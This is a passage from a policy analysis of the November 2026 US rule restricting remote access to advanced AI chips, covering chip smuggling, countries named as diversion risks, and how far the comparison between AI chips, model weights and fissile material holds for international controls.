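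Suppose a data centre in Spain has 10,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under this control. The customer then asks for another 400 chips, which would raise the total to 14.2 million TPP. BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the hardware, although no chip has moved, and the operator must apply to BIS for a licence before it agrees.

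Several provisions prevent companies from getting round the threshold. BIS adds up computing power across data centres that share work over a network as a single system. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the control can also apply when a firm from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. The control still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into its own servers.

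The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system may not generate new material such as text or images. Even this exception is uncertain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that, according to the rule's introduction, existing operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days, which seems to contradict the exception.

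### How low is the threshold?

The law firm WilmerHale considers the threshold "notably low". Its *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares it with the small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was more than twice as large. But the exemption limited how much an ordinary buyer could import without a licence, while the new threshold limits how much a data centre can provide to companies that the United States wants to exclude.

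A better comparison is with the computing power needed to train a leading model. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a company achieved 40 per cent of that speed, an assumed but fairly typical rate, its chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. Reaching the 10^26 operations that triggered the 2025 control on model weights would take more than ten years. A company at the threshold could not train a leading model from scratch in any useful time, though it could adapt an existing one or run it for many customers.

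Still, one reason to set the threshold this low is that a higher one would have let a company collect much more computing power by renting from several unconnected data centres. Renting just under the limit from each of ten would give it about 7,500 H100s. Training one large model across separate sites is difficult, and connecting them closely enough to do it well would probably make them linked data centres under the rule. But running copies of a finished model does not require such connections.

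### Five suspect countries, and one favoured one

The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS calls them countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". When reviewing an application, BIS considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate on enforcement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

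Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports on what it ships. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption does not cover the control on renting, so an American operator still needs permission to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

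Most transfers of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates require a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve applications, and certain named recipients need no licence. Malaysia has neither advantage. The difference may reflect security promises the Emirates have made. The published risk of diversion alone cannot explain it, because the Emirates are also a large re-export centre. The control on renting applies in both countries.

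BIS also narrowed the ways in which chip factories and packagers can show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data centre, because a Chinese company might avoid buying American chips by designing its own and ordering them from a foreign factory. According to Holland & Knight, a designer based outside certain allied countries and Taiwan cannot qualify as "authorised", so Israeli designers without separate approval face immediate disruption. The same rule formally repealed the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. Weights can be copied and sent over a network, so the controls on physical chips do little to stop a developer from transferring a finished model.

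### A worldwide rule with named targets

The table shows how the territory covered by the rules grew while the main targets stayed much the same.

| Rule | Where exporters need a licence | Whom the rule mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | Buyers in China |
| October 2023 | About 40 countries, and anywhere for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Those companies, and possible intermediaries |
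| January 2025, never enforced | Worldwide, with an exemption for 18 destinations | D:5 countries and Macau, with caps for most others |
| November 2026 | About 45 countries, and any data centre abroad that provides D:5 or Macau companies with more than 12 million TPP | Those companies, and buyers in countries with a risk of diversion |

The November rule applies in every foreign territory, in the sense that a data centre operator in Norway, Kenya or Japan must now check whether its customers are Chinese. But under this control the operator may rent any number of chips to an Indian or Brazilian company without a licence, even if that company has poor security or dangerous plans. A universal rule would set a condition for every customer, such as keeping the chips secure or not using them for weapons, whereas the November rule depends first on where the customer's parent company is based.

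BIS borrowed its list of restricted countries from arms controls, so the list only roughly fits the concern about Chinese AI developers. Katten names 24 countries in Group D:5, including Haiti, the Central African Republic and South Sudan. These three are on the list because of arms embargoes, and few of their companies are likely to rent 750 AI chips.

The American rule also places its duties on companies. The Malaysian and Norwegian governments have no obligations under it, whereas Resolution 1540 requires governments to pass and enforce laws. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in US export rules. These threats go well beyond anything the 1540 Committee can do to a state with weak controls, but they depend on the country wanting American chips and access to the American market.

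The control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not obviously cover a chip that stays in the United States while a Chinese customer uses it remotely. American authorities can investigate a data centre in the United States more easily than one abroad, but the customer may get the same computing power from either.

### Can BIS regulate the renting of chips?

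BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider did not ship anything to the user. It supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access to computing power. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether existing law allows every part of the November rule.

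The agency has a stronger case when a chip is being exported. If it may forbid the sale of a chip for use in a missile, it can plausibly forbid the sale of one that a restricted company will use over a network. Its case is weaker when a data centre received its chips lawfully years ago and has only signed a new customer. Calling that a transfer stretches the ordinary meaning of the word, since the chips have not moved or changed owner.

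BIS has also claimed that an older control already covered some rentals, requiring a licence if a restricted company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invited companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about earlier arrangements "contestable". Some rentals that officials now describe as violations may therefore have looked legal to the companies that arranged them.

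### What is known about smuggling

Smuggled chips are hard to count, so estimates of their number vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, China would have received nearly three times as many as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country through 2027. At the low end of the range, smuggling would have been a minor problem. The estimate is much stronger evidence that smuggling occurs than of its scale.

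Comparing trade records, as economists did to detect diversion to Russia, would work less well for AI chips. Malaysia and Singapore import so many servers for legitimate data centres that a few thousand missing ones would hardly show, and rented computing power does not appear in customs records.

Court cases provide firmer evidence about individual schemes. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. American prosecutors said the scheme had exported, or tried to export, H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million in less than a year. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or less than 4 per cent of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about the final users. Such cases confirm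 that smugglers use false paperwork and intermediaries. They cannot show how many schemes succeeded, because a rise in prosecutions may come from more smuggling or from better policing.

American authorities have reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips to detect diversion. The devices can reveal a shipment's route, but only for shipments that officials already thought worth tracking.

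According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent capacity in overseas data centres before the arrival of a rule restricting such rentals. Their hurry suggests that they expect the capacity to be valuable and the restriction to have some effect. It doesn't show how much they were already renting, or whether they will find other suppliers.

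### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. At the same assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 750 H100s would cost about $22 million, less than half of one per cent of Megaspeed's purchases. A single company of this size can therefore weaken the controls more than hundreds of small smugglers if its chips reach prohibited users.

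*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. VOA described disagreement within the Trump administration over what to do about Megaspeed, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a report that the government had wanted to put it on a restricted list. These accounts do not establish that chips were diverted.

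The Megaspeed case became a political crisis because of Jensen Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which he admitted before resigning as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The press has also reported American suspicions that Chinese intelligence was involved, which China rejects. The relationship does not establish that Nvidia knew of any diversion, or that any took place.

The scandal may nevertheless explain the timing of the November rule, which came out four days later. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy had driven the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Officials had been discussing remote access long before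 the scandal, so Doshi's explanation fits the rule's timing better than the policy itself.

The affair also shows why it matters to distinguish diversion from renting. If Megaspeed had moved controlled chips to China without a licence, it would have broken the existing rules. If it had kept every chip in Malaysia and served Chinese customers over a network, its legal position before November would have depended on details such as who had paid for the chips and how much of the data centre each customer used. Inspectors could discover diversion by counting the chips in the data centre, but a count would not reveal renting.

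### Chip makers, their critics and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024), which represents American chip companies, told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80 per cent of US chip sales and help to fund the research that keeps American companies ahead. That share covers every kind of chip, including many that no AI rule affects, so it overstates what the companies could lose from these controls. The industry's argument is more convincing if restricted buyers can get similar products elsewhere, because the controls would then shift sales from American companies to their rivals.

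Nvidia lobbied against the restrictions on remote access and argued that they would backfire on the United States. Some of the government's actions suggest that it also worries about competition. On the day it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei could violate American export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS would have had little reason to issue the warning if nobody outside China was likely to buy the chips. But their appeal depends on how well they perform and how many Huawei can make, and the warning contains no evidence on either.

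Supporters of stricter controls think remote access made the ban on sales easy to avoid. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little. Both parties therefore support tighter control, although licensed H200 sales make the US position less clear. The United States may allow a Chinese company to buy a chip for use in China while requiring a foreign data centre to get permission before renting that company 800 of the same chips.

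Renting could be preferable to selling because a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions, whereas a sold chip is hard to recover. The rules partly reflect this for chips above the H200's level. BIS presumes it will refuse a sale to a Chinese company but considers remote access case by case. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what factors it will use, so the practical difference depends on its future decisions.

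China objects both to the restriction and to its reach into other countries. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The ministry also threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry had already called American chip measures "discriminatory" in June (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)).

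These complaints resemble the ones China has made at the UN about supplier groups, but the American rule is easier to criticize. Dozens of governments agreed on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, whereas the United States alone wrote the November rule, which companies around the world must follow if they want American chips. The rule also literally discriminates, since it treats companies differently according to where their parent companies are based. American officials would answer that this is the purpose, because they believe that China's government can use the computing power of Chinese companies for military and intelligence work.

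### The countries named as diversion risks

Malaysia had begun tightening its own controls before the United States listed it. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit for the export, trans-shipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Shortly before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Inspectors could then compare the two figures. If a data centre reported 10,000 chips that would use 10 megawatts at full power but drew only 3 megawatts for months, an inspector would have a reason to visit, although the chips might only be idle or delayed.

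This check would detect missing chips but not identify remote customers, because a data centre that rents all its capacity to a Chinese company uses as much power as one that serves Malaysian hospitals. Enforcing the American threshold also requires knowing who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power each receives. Malaysia's disclosures could therefore help detect diversion, but data centres and their suppliers would still have to do most of the checking of remote customers.

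A country in Malaysia's position has reasons both to cooperate with the rule and to resent it. Better export controls may help its companies obtain licences, because BIS considers the quality of a country's controls. But the exemption for American-owned buyers gives foreign competitors an advantage in Malaysia's market, and Malaysia had no vote on the standard by which BIS judges it. FATF gives a listed country an action plan and a visit to confirm that it has completed the plan. The summary of the November rule explains how the United States can add countries to its list, but mentions no comparable procedure for removing them.

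The choice of five countries may also become outdated quickly. An earlier press report included Norway and South Africa, but the issued rule leaves them out. As the example of the three transit states showed, a buyer who can move goods through another country has little reason to stay in one that has tightened its checks. Moving helps less with rented chips, because the worldwide threshold applies to customers wherever they are. A buyer of smuggled chips needs only a country that is not yet on the list and a company there that suppliers have no reason to suspect.

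## Where the comparison with fissile material breaks down

The American chip rules measure computing power and track hardware from seller to user, much as nuclear inspectors measure plutonium and track it through a plant. Many people who want wider controls on AI make this comparison because governments have decades of practice in controlling access to fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. How much of that practice would apply to AI depends on which part of AI a government is trying to control. Chips resemble fissile material in several useful ways, but the weights of a trained model hardly resemble it.

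### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They argue that chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive to produce and require intricate factories. The amount of computing power also strongly influences what a model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. And officials can count and inspect chips, which they cannot do with an algorithm. They therefore want sellers to record where each chip goes, inspectors to check that it is still there, and owners to provide proof when they scrap it.

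Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on nuclear history to explain why they expect rivals to cooperate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country gained if terrorists got hold of them. Hendrycks and colleagues think China could likewise come to want chips kept from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. That would call for two different rules, a universal duty to keep chips from terrorists and an embargo on the pariah states.

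*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares how enriched uranium and AI models are produced. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate, and other plants enrich it. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. But the chip industry is more concentrated. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips depend on a single company. This favours country-specific controls, because a few supplier governments can deny chips to a buyer without the help of 190 other governments.

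But the same paper points out that a chip does the processing. It is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. In one respect this strengthens the case for controls, because Kemp found that many states could build a basic centrifuge in an ordinary workshop, while nobody can make an advanced AI chip that way. The comparison with centrifuges also means that the counterpart of highly enriched uranium is the trained model, which anyone who has the file can copy.

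| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at borders | Emits radiation, though shielding can hide it | Nothing distinctive when switched off | Can cross a border over a network |
| Amount that matters | Kilograms | From a few chips to hundreds of thousands, depending on the task | One copy |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years | Indefinite, though newer models overtake it |
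| Civilian use | Small for weapons-usable material | Nearly the whole market | Nearly the whole market |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Routine | Routine, through a developer's online service |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Cheap and exact |
| Substitutes | Almost none for a bomb | Older chips, rival makers' chips, better software | Other models of similar ability |

### Eight kilograms of plutonium and one per cent of a year's chips

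The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. If all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's missing uranium were enriched to 60 per cent, they would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

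The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms is less than 0.002 per cent of the world's separated plutonium, which exceeds 500 tonnes. A single theft of that size could be enough for a bomb, while a theft of a few grams would not. Some critics consider the figure too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. But physics limits the disagreement to a fairly narrow range, and the agency has used the same figure for decades.

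AI chips have no comparable minimum. If manufacturers shipped the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, a round number used for illustration, smugglers who diverted 1 per cent of them would have the equivalent of 100,000, and the other buyers would still have 99 times as much new computing power. Diverting a tenth as many would give the smugglers a tenth of the capacity.

A loss of 1 per cent could still matter a great deal. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The abandoned American rule of 2025 would have controlled a model's weights at that level. A hundred chips would need about 80 years. A trafficker who wants to train a leading model must therefore get very large shipments past customs, or many smaller ones, whereas one shipment of plutonium may be enough.

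Small leaks matter less for computing chips than for fissile material, which weakens the argument that a universal rule is necessary because a trafficker needs only one careless port. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that some people will always get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think controls could still govern the most powerful models. This difference favours country-specific rules, which can slow a rival's progress even if some chips get through.

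Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in liquid or mixed into powder, and measures it to within 1 per cent. The measured total could be off by 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips can give inspectors a serial number for each one. Exact counts would help enforce any kind of rule, provided inspectors can get into the building.

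### What a customs officer or a satellite can detect

Ports can install detectors for the radiation that uranium and plutonium emit, although lead shielding can hide highly enriched uranium. A switched-off chip emits no such radiation and looks to a customs officer much like any other circuit board. Border checks on chips therefore rely on paperwork and tip-offs, a limitation that favours neither universal nor country-specific rules.

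Large data centres are much easier to find than chips in transit because they use a great deal of electricity and give off heat that shows up in infrared images. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this coarse monitoring as possible with existing technology. But electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to hide the training.

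The need to find data centres favours a universal rule, because a host government can find them more easily than a foreign one can. The host government has the electricity bills and building permits, and it can send inspectors. A foreign government may see a hot roof in a satellite image, but it cannot enter the building without permission.

Chips are easier to regulate than fissile material in one respect, because manufacturers can build controls into them. A chip could estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down in a country where it is not allowed. The same feature could enforce country-specific rules by blocking one named country, or universal rules by requiring registration everywhere, depending on who writes the software and whether other governments trust them.

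### Age, substitutes and ordinary trade

Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, so material stolen in the 1990s is still dangerous. AI chips fall behind within a few years as manufacturers bring out faster ones. This favours a country-specific embargo for a government competing with a rival, because past leaks matter much less if the embargo stops new ones. Ageing offers less protection against a terrorist group that wants one specific capability and doesn't need to keep up with anyone. As developers find ways to do the same work with less computing power, the group's old chips become more useful.

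A bomb maker has almost no substitute for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but an AI developer who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can combine more older ones, buy from Huawei or improve its software. Sastry and colleagues advise against regulating consumer chips and expect that some risky capabilities will eventually run on hardware that nobody controls. Substitutes are a particular problem for country-specific denial, as Russia's purchases of Chinese machine tools show. A rule that bound all chip-making states would leave fewer alternatives, but China would have to agree to it.

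Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, so governments can restrict weapons-usable material tightly without shutting down an industry. Nearly all AI chips, by contrast, go to civilian data centres that serve banks, hospitals, film studios and online shops. If every state had to approve every sale, officials would spend most of their time on harmless buyers. That burden favours rules that single out a few destinations, or a universal rule that applies only to very large purchases.

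Unlike plutonium, AI chips can be used remotely, and customers rent them this way every day. The American limit on such rentals covers only companies based in named countries, so a terrorist group could avoid it by using a front company elsewhere. A universal duty on data centres to identify their customers would work better against such a group.

### Why one copy of the weights is enough

The comparison fails most clearly for model weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. At one byte per parameter, a model that size takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Running one copy would take about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, while training such a model usually takes thousands.

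Nuclear accounting works because stolen material, such as plutonium, leaves a shortfall that should show up in the next inventory. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original with the developer, so an inspector who examined the file would find nothing missing.

Random checks have a related problem, which is that they will probably miss a single compromised chip. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with a tamper-resistant device that enforces rules about their use, and suggest that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them, but if someone had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Breaking the rules on a large scale would take many compromised chips, but extracting a powerful model may take only one.

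Nuclear technology also involves secret information, but a weapon design is of little use without fissile material. An AI model's weights already contain the result of training, which is the expensive step, so downloading stolen weights is more like obtaining enriched uranium than obtaining a weapon design.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so chip controls can limit how many copies run at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about automated research, which would probably require both a capable model and unmonitored chips. Limiting chips matters less if an attacker needs only a few good answers, for example about why a virus is not growing.

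Unlike stolen fissile material, model weights leaked from one developer can supply buyers everywhere, which favours a universal duty to keep weights secure. At present, that duty would mainly affect the few countries where companies train leading models. Once the weights are public, neither universal nor country-specific rules can retrieve them.

### A lag of a few months

Developers also give weights away on purpose. A company that offers a model only through an online service can monitor its users, update the model or withdraw it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out. It loses those powers when it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the result as permanent access, and recommends a tiered approach in which developers release only what they can show to be safe.

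The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the average lag as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, it was six to seven months in October 2026. These figures may understate the lag, because developers can tune their models to public tests. Even if the true lag were twice as long, a capability now available only through a monitored service would be free to download in about a year.

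Open-weight models already have skills that concern security officials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 tests of practical knowledge for biological work, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The best models in that comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A written test does not show that a novice could make a pathogen. The evidence on hacking is more direct. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes had not yet reached users, but they revealed where the flaws were.

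There is also a safety argument against restricting open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns in its subtitle that restrictions on access may undermine the safety they are meant to protect. That could happen if outside researchers could no longer examine leading models, or if users switched to models from developers who test less. This risk is a good reason to limit any restriction to dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason to publish a model that has them.

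Open-weight release especially undermines country-specific rules. An American ban on sending weights to China achieves little if a Chinese company publishes a similar model a few months later, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. A rule on releases would therefore have to bind at least the United States and China. If only those two followed it, developers elsewhere could catch up and publish, so this difference from fissile material favours a universal rule in the long run.

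### Pathogens as a closer comparison

Someone with a tiny sample of a bacterium can grow more of it, so pathogens resemble model weights more closely than plutonium does. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that an army scientist had grown the spores from a flask in his laboratory, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove this. Weighing the flask would have been a poor way to detect a theft from it, because a trace of the contents is enough to start a new culture.

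Governments protect pathogens mainly by vetting laboratory staff, restricting access and checking who orders samples, and many DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. An AI developer can similarly vet its engineers, limit who can copy model weights and record every transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues also draw this parallel. They argue that a published recipe for a biological weapon would be "irreversibly proliferated", as would the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

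Pathogens are still harder to use than model weights, because they have to stay alive and an attacker needs practical skill to grow and spread them. Many also occur in nature, so secure laboratories cannot hold every sample, whereas a new model exists only where its developer has stored it. A published genome is even more like model weights, because anyone can copy it. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses a machine to turn it into DNA, so controls fall on the companies that run those machines, much as controls on a published model would fall on data centres.

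A careless laboratory in any country can endanger all the others, which favours a universal rule for both model weights and pathogens. But the biological rules are a less encouraging precedent than the nuclear ones, because the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds only partial precedents in other fields, including the Australia Group's export controls, IAEA accounting and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also notes that a developer's decision about releasing a biological model determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards.

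### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

The IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. AI rules often use thresholds too. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and imposes extra duties on its developer. But Ansari points out that the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if the largest model barely exceeded a threshold when lawmakers set it, the largest model three years later would use about 64 times the threshold amount, and many smaller models would exceed it too.

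Efficiency gains create the opposite problem, because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score and estimates how much computing power some of the models it scores used.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
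| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the computing power, yet only GPT-4 is above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with little more than 1 per cent of the estimated operations. These comparisons are rough, because Epoch AI marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and a smaller model's total may leave out the training of a larger model whose output it learned from. The score also measures general ability rather than danger.

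Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between computing power and test performance. That finding and the table can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The correlation covers fifteen orders of magnitude, from tiny models to huge ones, and over such a range more computing power clearly produces better models. A regulator has to set a threshold among recent models that differ much less, where better methods can outweigh a hundredfold difference in computing power.

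Small AI models have become much more capable without growing much larger. In July 2023 a Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored about 15 per cent on a test of school mathematics, and in May 2026 a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93 per cent, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). Developers have had years to train for that well-known test, so the improvement probably overstates the gain in general ability. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched leading models released up to a year earlier.

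Limits on chips go out of date for the same reason. The 750 or so H100s that a data centre is allowed to rent to Chinese companies under the November 2026 rule would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about five months to perform the number Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer would need longer in practice, because experiments and failed attempts also use computing power.

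Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year. Open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models, so a newly restricted capability could become free to download before a yearly review takes place. This speed of change favours any arrangement, universal or country-specific, that lets someone change the thresholds quickly. A national agency can do this more easily than 193 governments, so a universal rule would need to leave the thresholds out of its main text.

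### Private companies where nuclear rules expect governments

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one acting without the lawful authority of any state. This definition is fairly easy to apply to nuclear material, because states own most of the world's weapons-usable stock and license the companies that handle the rest. It covers a trafficker but not a licensed enrichment company.

Private companies build the leading AI models, and most countries do not require a licence to train one. If the Security Council copied Resolution 1540 and prohibited non-state actors from developing AI models above some level of capability, the prohibition would apply to anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority. It is unclear whether that includes a company that breaks no law but holds no licence. If so, the resolution would ban much of the industry. Otherwise, it would cover few developers except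 criminals, who are unlikely to train the most powerful models. Governments could settle the question by licensing developers, but each would then decide for itself which dangerous projects to authorise.

Companies also have incentives to share their technology that the owners of plutonium lack. A developer may publish a model's weights to attract users, recruit researchers or weaken a competitor. This difference favours a universal rule that obliges each government to supervise its own companies, because controls on a list of hostile countries would not cover a careless developer at home or in an allied country. It also makes such a rule harder to negotiate, since governments would be restricting some of their most valuable firms.

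### What critics and defenders make of the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such lessons most often object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to monitor, that private companies dominate the field, and that the technology changes too fast for international institutions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats speed as the main difference between the two technologies, which it compares by their possible consequences rather than their physics.

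The critics' political objection is at least as serious. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 gave governments a shared idea of what they were trying to prevent, but they have no such agreement about AI. In one study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This weakens the expectation that China will help track chips as Russia helped secure uranium. China is the main target of American chip controls, so it has less reason to help enforce them.

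Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that it can be useful without being close. Researchers can use its concepts to describe rivalry, discuss ambitious proposals more easily, and learn about past mistakes. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's advantage.

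This defence works better for research than for legislation, because showing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful but doesn't provide a policy that would succeed. Baker, another researcher in the review, offers the most practical reply to the critics. He argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips. That is plausible for training very large models, which takes many chips in one place or at closely linked sites, but focusing on chips would not help inspectors find copied model weights.

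Sastry and colleagues add that governments may have less time to learn from mistakes with AI weights than they had with nuclear material. Governments built the nuclear rules over decades, mostly in response to crises. India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They could learn this way because each mistake gave one country or one network a limited amount of material. If the first crisis over AI weights begins with a published model, anyone who wants a copy may have one before governments agree on a response.

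## Proposals for a universal duty to control AI chips and models

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw private work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including attempts and assistance, whatever tools people use. If a group asks a chatbot how to produce a nerve agent and starts work, it is already committing a crime under any law that implements the paragraph properly, and anyone who knowingly runs an AI model for the group is an accomplice. But the paragraph deals with weapons, so it doesn't oblige states to control AI chips or model weights before someone misuses them. Several researchers have proposed ways to create such a duty.

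### Where the definitions of 2004 stop

In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) points out that the resolution's term "means of delivery" already covers an autonomous system specially designed to carry these weapons. The term would cover a self-steering drone built to spread anthrax but not a crop-spraying drone with the same software, even though a terrorist could use either one to spread anthrax.

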